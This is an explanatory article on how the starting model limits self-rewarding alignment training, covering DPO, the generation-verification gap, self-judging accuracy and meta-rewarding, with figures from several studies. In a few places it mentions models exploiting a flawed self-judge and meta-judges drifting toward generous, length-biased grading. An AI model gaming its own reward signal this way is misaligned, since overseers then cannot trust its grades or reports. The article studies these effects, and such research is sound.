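# How the starting language model limits self-improvement in iterative alignment

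## Training a model on its own judgements

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns by predicting text that people wrote. Developers then train it further, often under the name "alignment", to give the answers that people want. This later training needs some signal for which answers are good. For years people supplied that signal, but in a newer family of methods the model grades its own answers. It answers a prompt several times and grades each answer, and the training procedure then adjusts it to produce answers like the well-graded ones more often. The process then repeats with the adjusted model. Each pass is a round, and the model before the first round is the starting model (papers also call it the initial or base model).

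The open questions are how much the final model depends on the starting model and whether enough rounds of training can produce a model that does things the starting model could not.

### Policies, rewards and the penalty for drifting

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

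Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability it gives to each of them. This works well, but someone has to write the examples. A reward is a number that scores an existing answer, so providing one requires less than writing an example. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that scored high.

Chasing reward without restraint tends to go wrong, so trainers subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model from just before the reward training began. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of reward training to text, already has this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety,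 where an unrestrained model might settle on a single high-scoring answer. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Roughly, it is how much more probable the new model makes its own answers than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over answers. Trainers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

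where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, and β sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

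Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt with a better and a worse answer. The update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, relative to the reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The algorithm works the same way whether a person or a machine picked the better answer, which is a large part of why it was so easy to adopt for self-training.

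### One round on one prompt

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mind the Gap* that most self-training methods share three steps: generate several answers, verify them with the same model, and update the model towards the answers that did well.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model samples four answers to a prompt and grades each from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. Because the grades vary from one run to the next, the model grades each answer three times and the grades are averaged. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, unless they tie. The first round of DPO used just under 4,000 such pairs, and the resulting model wrote and graded the answers for the next round. A cruder alternative discards every answer graded below some threshold and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

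Suppose, for example, that the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the starting model can give only three answers. The model grades its own answers, and those grades are used directly as the reward. β is 1, and the latest model is the reference in each round.

| Answer | Grade | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky reflects the sea | 2 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
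| Air scatters sunlight | 3 | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Air scatters blue light far more than red | 5 | 1% | 11% | 54% |

The starting model affects every step of this calculation, beginning with the answers it proposes. The formula behind the table covers all three answers, but a real round uses only the samples it draws. Four samples include the 1% answer about 4% of the time, and otherwise the round has no answer that would score a 5. Song and colleagues note that if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, selection cannot improve it.

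The starting model also grades the answers, and the update does not correct its grading mistakes. If it swaps the top and bottom grades, giving the reflected-sea answer a 5 and the best explanation a 2, the same formula raises the probability of the reflected-sea answer from 60% to 92% in a single round.

Finally, the starting model anchors the update, because the reward factor multiplies its probabilities. This is why the best explanation still has the lowest probability after round 1, despite its top grade. Ordinary DPO keeps one reference model throughout, but *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an iterative version that takes the current model as the reference in each round, which loosens the anchor. If the grades stay the same, two rounds at β = 1 in the example give exactly the same probabilities as one round at β = 0.5, and a third round would bring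 the best explanation to 91%. This result follows from the formula and only hints at what happens in practice, where grades change as the model changes and each round uses only samples.

### Where the reward comes from

In human-feedback training, the reward comes indirectly from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers that the model had produced; the two datasets covered about 13,000 and 33,000 prompts, respectively. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions then served as the reward on a further 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the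 original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

Self-rewarding training removes people from that chain. A self-reward is a score for an answer, derived only from the model being trained. One example is a grade the model gives its own answer, and a model used this way is a self-judge. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue others that need no grading prompt. Some score an answer by how confidently the model produced it, and others by whether it matches the most common final answer among the model's samples.

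Such a system still depends on human judgement, however. The starting model that Yuan and colleagues used had already learned from 3,200 human-written answers and from 1,630 example gradings that the researchers kept because they agreed with human rankings. Descriptions of a method as running "without external feedback" usually cover only the training from round one onward, and the starting model may already reflect a good deal of human judgement.

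Training with a checker replaces the reward model with a program. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the program compares a maths answer with the known solution or tests whether a text obeys a stated constraint. An answer that passes the check receives a fixed reward, and any other answer receives zero. This is an external reward, meaning a score that depends on something outside the model: a reference answer, a program run, a proof checker, a stronger model or a person. Training with a checker is possible only for tasks where someone can supply the answer or write the check.

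Many systems combine a model's own judgements with checkable rewards. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using checkable rewards for subjects like maths and code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own outputs in pairs. The developers keep retraining this critic on the checkable tasks so that its more subjective judgements stay tied to verifiable results. *AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound, uses a critic with the same weights as the model it judges to compare lines of reasoning in pairs. The total reward adds the critic's score to a reward for the correct final answer. The critic's score distinguishes between lines of reasoning that earn the same reward for their final answers.

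When a mixed system improves, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from self-judgement. The field's terminology does not make this clearer. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement to include the use of teacher models, verifiers and separate reward models, provided that the loop runs without continuous human supervision. The definition is reasonable for studying automation, but it means that a result on "self-improvement" may be very weak evidence about self-reward, so readers have to check where the score came from each time.

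The more obvious reason to train a model without human labels is that expert labels are expensive, and the supply of experts does not grow with the number of prompts. The other reason is that models have begun to work on tasks that people cannot reliably grade. Both He and colleagues and Yang and colleagues argue that human feedback stops being a useful guide on such tasks. Song and colleagues add that whoever is training the strongest model has no stronger model to borrow judgements from.

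Using a model as its own judge to go beyond human graders requires far more of the starting model than using it to save money. To save money, the model only has to grade about as well as the people it replaces, and a developer can test that on a sample. A model meant to go beyond human graders has to be right in cases where nobody can easily tell whether it is right.

### What "the starting model sets the limit" could mean

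This section examines the claim that a model cannot exceed what the starting model already contains by training on its own judgements. He and colleagues come close to asserting this for rewards based on confidence and agreement, which in their analysis amplify the preferences a model already has and add nothing new. Fu and colleagues, using a simplified self-reward, prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Part of this apparent contradiction may be real, but "what the starting model contains" is vague enough to cover several claims, and discussions of self-training often conflate them.

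One limit, the information limit, is that no new information enters the loop, because the model generates both the answers and the grades. Training on them can only rearrange information the model already had. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from this puzzle and connects it with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

The judging limit is how well the model can recognise better answers when it grades them. If its grades do not rise with the real quality of the answers, there is no reason to expect that training towards high grades will produce better answers.

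Coverage is how much probability the starting model gives to the answers that training should reach. The coverage limit applies to the model's role as the writer of answers, because a model cannot reinforce answers it almost never produces. The starting model gave a probability of 1% to the best explanation of why the sky is blue.

A model can easily have either the judging limit or the coverage limit without the other. One model might recognise every correct proof it is given but fail to write one in a million attempts, and more samples could help it. Another might write a correct proof in a third of its attempts but grade it no higher than its failures. That model needs a better judge, and more samples would do nothing for it. The information limit applies to both equally, but it does not by itself determine how good either could become, because that depends on how much information the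 model contains that its ordinary answers do not show.

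## How well a model can judge its own answers

Researchers can directly measure how well a model judges its own answers when the task has an answer key. The model answers a question many times and grades each answer without seeing the key. The researchers then check the grades against the key. Essays and advice have no answer key, so almost all precise knowledge about self-judging comes from maths, puzzles and factual questions.

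### The gain from keeping the answers a judge prefers

Song and colleagues measure a judge by how much its grades could improve the model that writes the answers. Their generation-verification gap is the gain in average answer quality from keeping, or giving more weight to, the answers the judge prefers:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(x,y)], \qquad \pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)$$

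Here u is the true quality of an answer (for example, 1 if right and 0 if wrong), and w is a weight that depends on the judge's grade. Both averages are taken over prompts as well as answers. The exponential factor in reward training is one possible weight. Discarding every answer graded below a threshold is the same as giving those answers weight 0 and the rest weight 1. On any single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality divided by the average weight, so it is positive exactly when better answers tend to get more weight.

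Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and when the model judges them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 30 wrong, so 51.6% of the kept answers are right. The gap between this and the original 40% is 11.6 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, no matter how accurate its answers were. If it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap would be negative, and training on the kept answers would make the model worse.

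With p for the share of answers that are right, a for the share of right answers the judge accepts and b for the share of wrong ones, the calculation is

$$\text{share right among kept answers} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to predict how much a model gains by answering repeatedly until the judge accepts an answer. The paper warns against rating judges by the share of verdicts they get right. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but doesn't improve the model's accuracy.

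The same judge is worth different amounts to different generators. A generator that is already 99% right can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement on that prompt and then averages over prompts. For the judge in the example, treating all the answers as answers to one prompt:

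| Right before judging | Right among kept answers | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 2.8 | 2.9% |
| 40% | 51.6% | 11.6 | 19.4% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 3.5 | 35.1% |

The relative gap rises down the table although the judge never changes, which matters for interpreting the experiments below.

A positive gap does not guarantee a better model. Song and colleagues name three conditions for improvement: the answers must vary in quality, the grades must carry information about that quality, and the update must produce a model about as good as the kept answers. The model then improves by at least the gap minus whatever is lost in the update. Benchmark scores can misrepresent this improvement, because fine-tuning sometimes raises them merely by teaching the model the expected answer format. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the gap from the model's samples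 before any training.

### Gaps in the models of 2023 and 2024

The study measured the gap in base models, which have had pretraining but no later tuning, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model answered every question 128 times and graded each answer once. The study used several grading methods. In multiple-choice grading, the grade is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In reasoned grading, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the last method, a knock-out tournament, the model compares answers in pairs.

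On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, because their gaps are zero or negative under nearly all the grading methods. In the full results, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters fits this description, with gaps between −3.7 and 0.4 points, but Qwen-2 at the same size gained up to 4.6 points from multiple-choice grading, and Llama-2 7B gained up to 2.3. With reasoned grading, both gaps stayed below one point. It is safer to conclude that very small models have little to gain and that the gain depends heavily on how the researcher asks for the grade.

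Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment that went on to train the models, reported in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Google's Gemma 3 models judged each of their own solutions several times, and the researchers kept only solutions on which the verdicts mostly agreed. One round of DPO on the resulting pairs raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%, but raised the 4-billion model's from 31.0% to 40.7%. The same round with true labels took the larger model to 46.6%, so training on its own judgements gave roughly three-fifths of the gain from true labels. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts carry more signal than noise. That figure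 is based on a handful of model sizes from one family and does not follow from the formula.

Song and colleagues' main finding is that, for larger models, the relative gap grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. With answers scored from 1 to 10, the relative gap in the Qwen-1.5 family rose from 3.1% at 1.8 billion parameters to 15.0% at 72 billion, with a dip in between. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

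Some of this growth would happen even if judging never improved, as in the table above, because larger models start with more right answers. For better evidence, Song and colleagues used models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families to build a grid of pairings in which one model writes the answers and another judges them. The gap grew with the judge's pretraining when the generator was fixed, but shrank with the generator's pretraining when the judge was fixed, because the errors of generators with more pretraining were harder to spot. Judging therefore improves with scale, but a larger model that judges itself also has a harder job, because the answers come from an equally strong generator.

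The trend is also a weak guide to alignment training, which usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. When Song and colleagues repeated the measurement on instruction-tuned versions, the trend disappeared in both Qwen families they tested. It held in Llama-2, but they tested only three models from that family.

The measured gap probably underestimates how well a model can judge its own answers. Reasoned scores lose a lot of information because they cluster at the top of the scale, and 10 was the most common score in every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted. Different grading methods also make different mistakes, so combining them can help. For Qwen-2 1.5B, keeping only answers that passed both the multiple-choice filter and the score filter gave a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 and 2.8 respectively for each filter alone, without using any information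 from outside the model. The limit on judging therefore depends on both the model and how its judgement is elicited, and better elicitation can raise it a little.

### Tasks that are easy to check in principle

The usual argument for self-training is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, while solving it may take a long search. But in trivia, someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia can't check an answer much more easily than they can give one. Song and colleagues tested both kinds of task, using factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset for trivia and 288 4-by-4 puzzles for Sudoku. The table gives accuracy and then the gap in points for the Qwen-2 models. The grade for maths is the 1-to-10 score.

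| Parameters | School maths | Trivia | 4-by-4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2%, gap 0.6 | 6.5%, gap −0.1 | 0.7%, gap −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8%, gap 2.8 | 13.9%, gap 0.0 | 0.6%, gap 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4%, gap 2.0 | 29.1%, gap 0.8 | 2.1%, gap −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7%, gap 2.1 | 41.5%, gap 0.3 | 8.8%, gap 17.0 |

The trivia results fit the argument. Even the largest model, which answered 41% of the questions correctly, gained less than a point from its own grades. This evidence is limited because the trivia test used only multiple-choice grading, which was the less stable of the two methods on maths.

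Contrary to the argument's prediction, most models gained nothing from checking their own Sudoku grids, even though Sudoku has the widest theoretical gap between solving and checking of the three tasks. One 72-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its accuracy, from 8.8% to about 26%. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2, while the 70-billion versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 got slightly worse, so size alone was not enough. Song and colleagues guess that models see a lot of checked maths in pretraining and very little checked Sudoku, but they proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it.

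A task is easy to check in principle if some short procedure separates right answers from wrong ones. Complexity theory settles whether such a procedure exists, but it has almost no bearing on whether a particular model can carry it out reliably on the answers it has to judge. Only the model's ability matters for self-training, because a procedure that the starting model cannot execute supplies no reward.

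Models often don't use a short procedure for checking an answer even when one exists. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning that judges wrote before giving a verdict and found that judges tend to solve the problem again and compare results. A judge that gets its own solution wrong then rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A judge that works this way makes little use of any difference between checking and solving.

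Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found a similar dependence when they asked models to pick the better of two answers. Models that solved more problems judged better, and putting the correct answer in the prompt raised judging accuracy to about 95% for all of them. Solving ability therefore seems to limit judging, but the models also misjudged 15% to 35% of the problems they could solve when asked directly. The researchers attribute this to the change of task, since models solve problems less well while judging someone else's attempt. A starting model can therefore misjudge an answer even when it has the knowledge to judge it correctly.

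The distinction between reasoning and recall holds reasonably well across a wider range of tasks. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found larger gains from judging on Sudoku, logic formulas and maths than on general knowledge and specialist science. Gains were also smaller on matrix multiplication, where a model working by hand has no quicker way to check the product than to redo the calculation. But most of the gains came from pairing different models. When each model judged its own answers, the gains were small on every kind of task.

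### Why a model's own errors are hard for it to see

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and judges, a larger grid than Song and colleagues used. The same judge can do much better on one model's answers than on another's. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If 40% of the answers were right in both cases and the judge accepted 90% of the right ones, the gap (the rise in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers) would be 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 2 points for Qwen3-32B's.

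Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models make a mistake early and reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a good solution. A more capable judge does not necessarily help. On hard maths problems, judges' accuracy levelled off at around 65% (chance is 50%) after early gains, even as the judges got better at solving problems themselves.

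Lu and colleagues found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers it accepted. Judges from a different model family did best. Self-judging, the extreme case of similarity, gave the smallest gains of any pairing. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe a related failure in which a model may correct an error that a user shows it but leave the identical error in its own earlier output.

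Stronger models gained less from judging themselves in Lu and colleagues' data, but this can be consistent with the gain growing with pretraining compute. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models did gain somewhat from self-judging, in line with Song and colleagues. The gain was minimal for Qwen3 and for small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These models learned to reason at length before answering, and they often check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', against 1–2% for the older families. If a model has already caught the errors it can recognise while answering, judging the finished answer will find few more.

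Counting phrases is a crude test, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. Still, the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a gap near zero may mean that the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, or that it can and already uses that ability when it answers. Another round of self-judging would add little in either case, but the two models would otherwise be very different starting points, since only the second answers well.

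*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) is more favourable to self-judging. It reports that, across the models and tasks it covers, the answers a model chose from several candidates were typically better than its ordinary answers. Choosing the best of several is an easier test than accepting or rejecting each answer alone, because a judge that would accept every candidate may still rank them in a useful order. Methods that build preference pairs from the highest and lowest grades rely on this kind of ranking. The gap between chosen and ordinary answers can be positive everywhere and still be small, so the result does not conflict with the modest gaps that Song and colleagues and Lu and colleagues measured.

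### Facts in newer models

Models have improved a lot since Qwen-2, and the accuracy figures above are now mainly of historical interest. The trivia result in particular needs re-examining. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models learn to recognise facts before they learn to recall them.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to supply the fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was correct. Every model learned to recognize correct answers before it could recall them. Recall usually caught up with more training, but further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap because recall faded faster than recognition. When the researchers replaced a fact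 with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that judged its own answers this way would reward outdated answers along with current ones.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so Davidson and colleagues tested these models on facts with different amounts of internet coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, from 2002 to 2024. The models did poorly both at recalling obscure facts and at judging whether statements about them were correct, and did well at both for heavily covered facts. They could often recognise facts with intermediate coverage but not recall them. Averaged over the three datasets, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled 45% of the facts, accepted 82% of correct statements and rejected 64% of false ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled 65% of the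 facts, accepted 82% of correct statements and rejected 83% of false ones. More reasoning effort did not change recall, but it made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both correct and false statements.

So newer models can recognise facts that they fail to recall, and the old trivia result does not show that models are generally unable to judge their own factual answers. It is less clear how much a training loop could gain from this. Davidson and colleagues compare recall with yes-or-no questions, on which guessing already scores 50%, so the difference they measure between the two abilities is not the same as Song and colleagues' gap. The researchers also created the false statements themselves, for example by changing a basketball score by a few points. In self-training, the model produces the wrong answers and has already found them plausible. If GPT-5.4's acceptance rates carried over to its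 own answers, and all the facts were equally hard, the formula would give a gap of about 20 points. The true figure is probably much lower, for the same reasons that models judge their own maths poorly. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own answers, so their results do not establish the true figure.

They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because Natural Questions asks about well-covered facts, which models can recall as well as they can recognise. This can explain only part of the result, since the largest Qwen-2 model still got 59% of the questions wrong. Perhaps the model knew many of the facts well and most of the rest not at all, or multiple-choice grading missed some facts it could recognise. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

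The coverage limit also applies to models that can recognise facts they can't recall. Early in training, some models recognised the invented facts well above chance but recalled almost none of them, so a model judging its own answers would have almost no right ones to select.

### Whether practice at answering improves the judge

A weak judge might be only a temporary problem if training a model to answer better also made it a better judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using maths problems and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained one copy of each model to solve the problems and another only to say whether its own solutions were correct. Both copies then judged solutions written by a separate model.

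| Parameters | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge answers. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's judging improved nearly as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging, so the conclusion may not extend to bigger models. At every size, models that had only practised judging solved problems about as well as those that had practised solving, and they used fewer words.

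However, both kinds of training used the answer key. The copies that learned to judge received an external reward when their verdicts matched the true labels. A model that trains only on its own verdicts has no true labels to check them against.

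## Judging open-ended answers and values

Most of what people want from an aligned model has no answer key, such as how to reply to someone who is thinking of leaving their job, or how to refuse to help with a scam. To find out how well a model judges such answers, researchers must compare its grades with other judgments, usually human rankings or a stronger model's grades. Human rankings are expensive, and people disagree with one another. A stronger model is cheap to use, but it has its own biases, which the weaker model may share.

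### The self-rewarding loop in detail

Yuan and colleagues at Meta built the best-known system of this kind, starting from the base model Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned it on human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people also ranked several answers to the same prompt. The dataset has no written gradings, so a model trained only on the answers wrote the seed gradings, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the human rankings.

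The paper calls the model trained on the answers and the gradings "iteration 1", but this is the starting model, because it had not yet trained on any of its own judgements. The paper's three iterations therefore contain only two rounds of self-judged training.

In each round, a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of eight examples. The model in training answered them and graded its own answers. The grading prompt awards up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for addressing the basics usefully. The fourth point requires a clear, well-organised answer that reads as if an AI assistant wrote it. The fifth requires expert knowledge, no padding and a close fit to the question. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. None of the five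 criteria explicitly covers whether the answer is true or could do harm.

The model's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of this prompt. Before it had seen any example gradings, the model put 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did. With an older prompt that described the five scores as multiple-choice options, that figure fell to 26.6%, and the model's rankings correlated negatively with the human ones. Training on grades from the older prompt would probably have made the answers worse.

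The second round used 6,942 preference pairs, against just under 4,000 in the first. Yuan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on answers that the model had given a perfect 5. Adding 11,254 of these did not improve the model, which won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. The model's top grades were apparently not much use by themselves, and it improved only when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

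| | Trained on answers only | Starting model (answers and gradings) | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answer pairs in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

GPT-4 judged which model won each direct comparison. The round 1 model beat the starting model on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The round 2 model beat the round 1 model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

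### Whether an improving judge raises the ceiling

In human-feedback training, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains against it. Yuan and colleagues argue that the quality of this frozen model limits what the policy can learn. If one network both answers and grades, training it to follow instructions should also improve its grading, since a request to grade is itself an instruction. Each round would then begin with a better judge than the last, and the final judge could be better than any trained on the original human data alone. They add that this improvement probably levels off in practice.

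The judge improved slightly in both rounds. Agreement on pairs rose by 16.6 points across the table, but 13.6 of those points came from the seed gradings, before any self-judging. The two rounds added the other 3.0 points, on a test of just over 500 answers, where chance alone could easily move the result by a point. Rank correlation rose more over the two rounds (0.07) than with the seed gradings (0.03). A judge that learns to give fewer ties might gain on pairs without ordering the answers much better, which may explain some of the difference between the two measures.

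The answers improved far more than the judge did. Round 1 produced about half of the rise in the win rate, and the starting model gave all the grades in that round. In round 2, the judge's agreement with people was only 1.7 points higher. So most of the gain probably relied on grading ability that the model had before round 1. The experiment did not include a run with the judge frozen at the starting model, which would have shown how much the judge's improvement contributed.

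*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) studies rewards based on an evaluator model's answers to questions about an output. Its results depended much more on which model wrote the outputs than on which model evaluated them, and using the current model as its own evaluator did no noticeable harm. This gives some reason to think the evaluator's contribution is small, but the finding may not carry over to advice or ethics because some of the tasks had checkable answers.

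The "self-rewarding" method also relied on other models more than its name suggests. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had learned from more than a million human annotations. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, helped determine when to stop each round. Every 200 training steps, it compared the newest version's answers with the previous version's on 253 prompts. Stopping in time is a large part of what keeps a model from exploiting a flawed judge.

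GPT-4 graded the final results, and model judges tend to favor long answers. Over the two rounds the answers grew to 2.3 times their original length, so some of the rise in the win rate may reflect a bias toward length that GPT-4 and the self-judge shared. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers themselves and got results that agreed with the automatic ones, but they describe this check as preliminary.

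### Training the judge to judge

If practice at answering improves the judge only slightly, the obvious next step is to train the judge directly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also used the model as a "meta-judge" that grades its own gradings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, and trained it further on the example gradings from the earlier project.

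The model answers each prompt seven times and grades each answer eleven times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the model then compares the gradings two at a time, in both orders, and judges which applies the rubric more accurately. The best and worst gradings form a preference pair, so DPO can train the model's grading in the same way as its answering. To keep answers from getting longer, the procedure also favours the shorter answer when the grades are close.

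The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the grader and a statistical correction for length. The self-rewarding column shows a control run with the same starting model and preference for short answers, but without the meta-judge.

| | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| After round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| After round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
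| After round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| After round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Meta-rewarding scored higher, though most of the improvement over the four rounds also appeared without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with meta-rewarding and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

The evidence that the judge got better is less clear. Wu and colleagues had each model choose between pairs of answers. The final meta-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the control 53.0%, but random choices would agree 50% of the time, and the test had only 170 pairs. In a second test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. Meta-rewarding led by almost seven points after round 2, but after round 4 the two methods were level at about 64%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first and then fell.

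The meta-judge quickly became biased toward higher scores. At the start, when two gradings gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. Its preferences were supposed to reward accurate grading but came to reward generous grading, and the average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say that the meta-judge's biases, including a growing preference for whichever grading came first, hindered further progress in the third.

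Adding another layer of judging does not help if the new layer has the same faults. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the approach, lists shared model biases among its unsolved problems. An outside judge is not necessarily better. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the answers with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model with four times as many parameters. The win rate after the first round was 24.6%, lower than with the model's own grades. They suspect this was because Starling tends to score long answers higher.

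### Checking the judge against itself

Another group of methods looks for grades that the model cannot reproduce. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, start from the observation that a self-judge must often choose between two answers of about the same quality. Its choice is then close to arbitrary, but DPO treats it as fact. Their method has the previous round's model rank the same answers and measures how far the two rankings agree. The training loss then becomes

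$$C\,L(y \succ y') + (1-C)\,L(y' \succ y)$$

where L is the DPO loss for preferring one answer to the other, y is the answer that the current model prefers, and C reflects the agreement. With C = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With C = ½ the two terms pull equally hard in opposite directions, and the model learns to treat the answers as equally good.

Wang and colleagues designed this method for models of about 7 billion parameters, which they consider too weak to use a grading prompt well. They instead score an answer by how much more probable it is under the current model than under the reference model. This reward is somewhat circular because it favours answers that earlier training already made more likely. They prove that the basic procedure, without the consistency term, converges, but convergence doesn't guarantee good answers.

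Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared that probability-based score with the same model's grades when prompted. In a self-rewarding run with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of answer pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. At least one of them therefore carried very little information about quality. Zhou, Guo and colleagues then penalised disagreement and trained only on pairs where the two signals matched, and they reported a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate.

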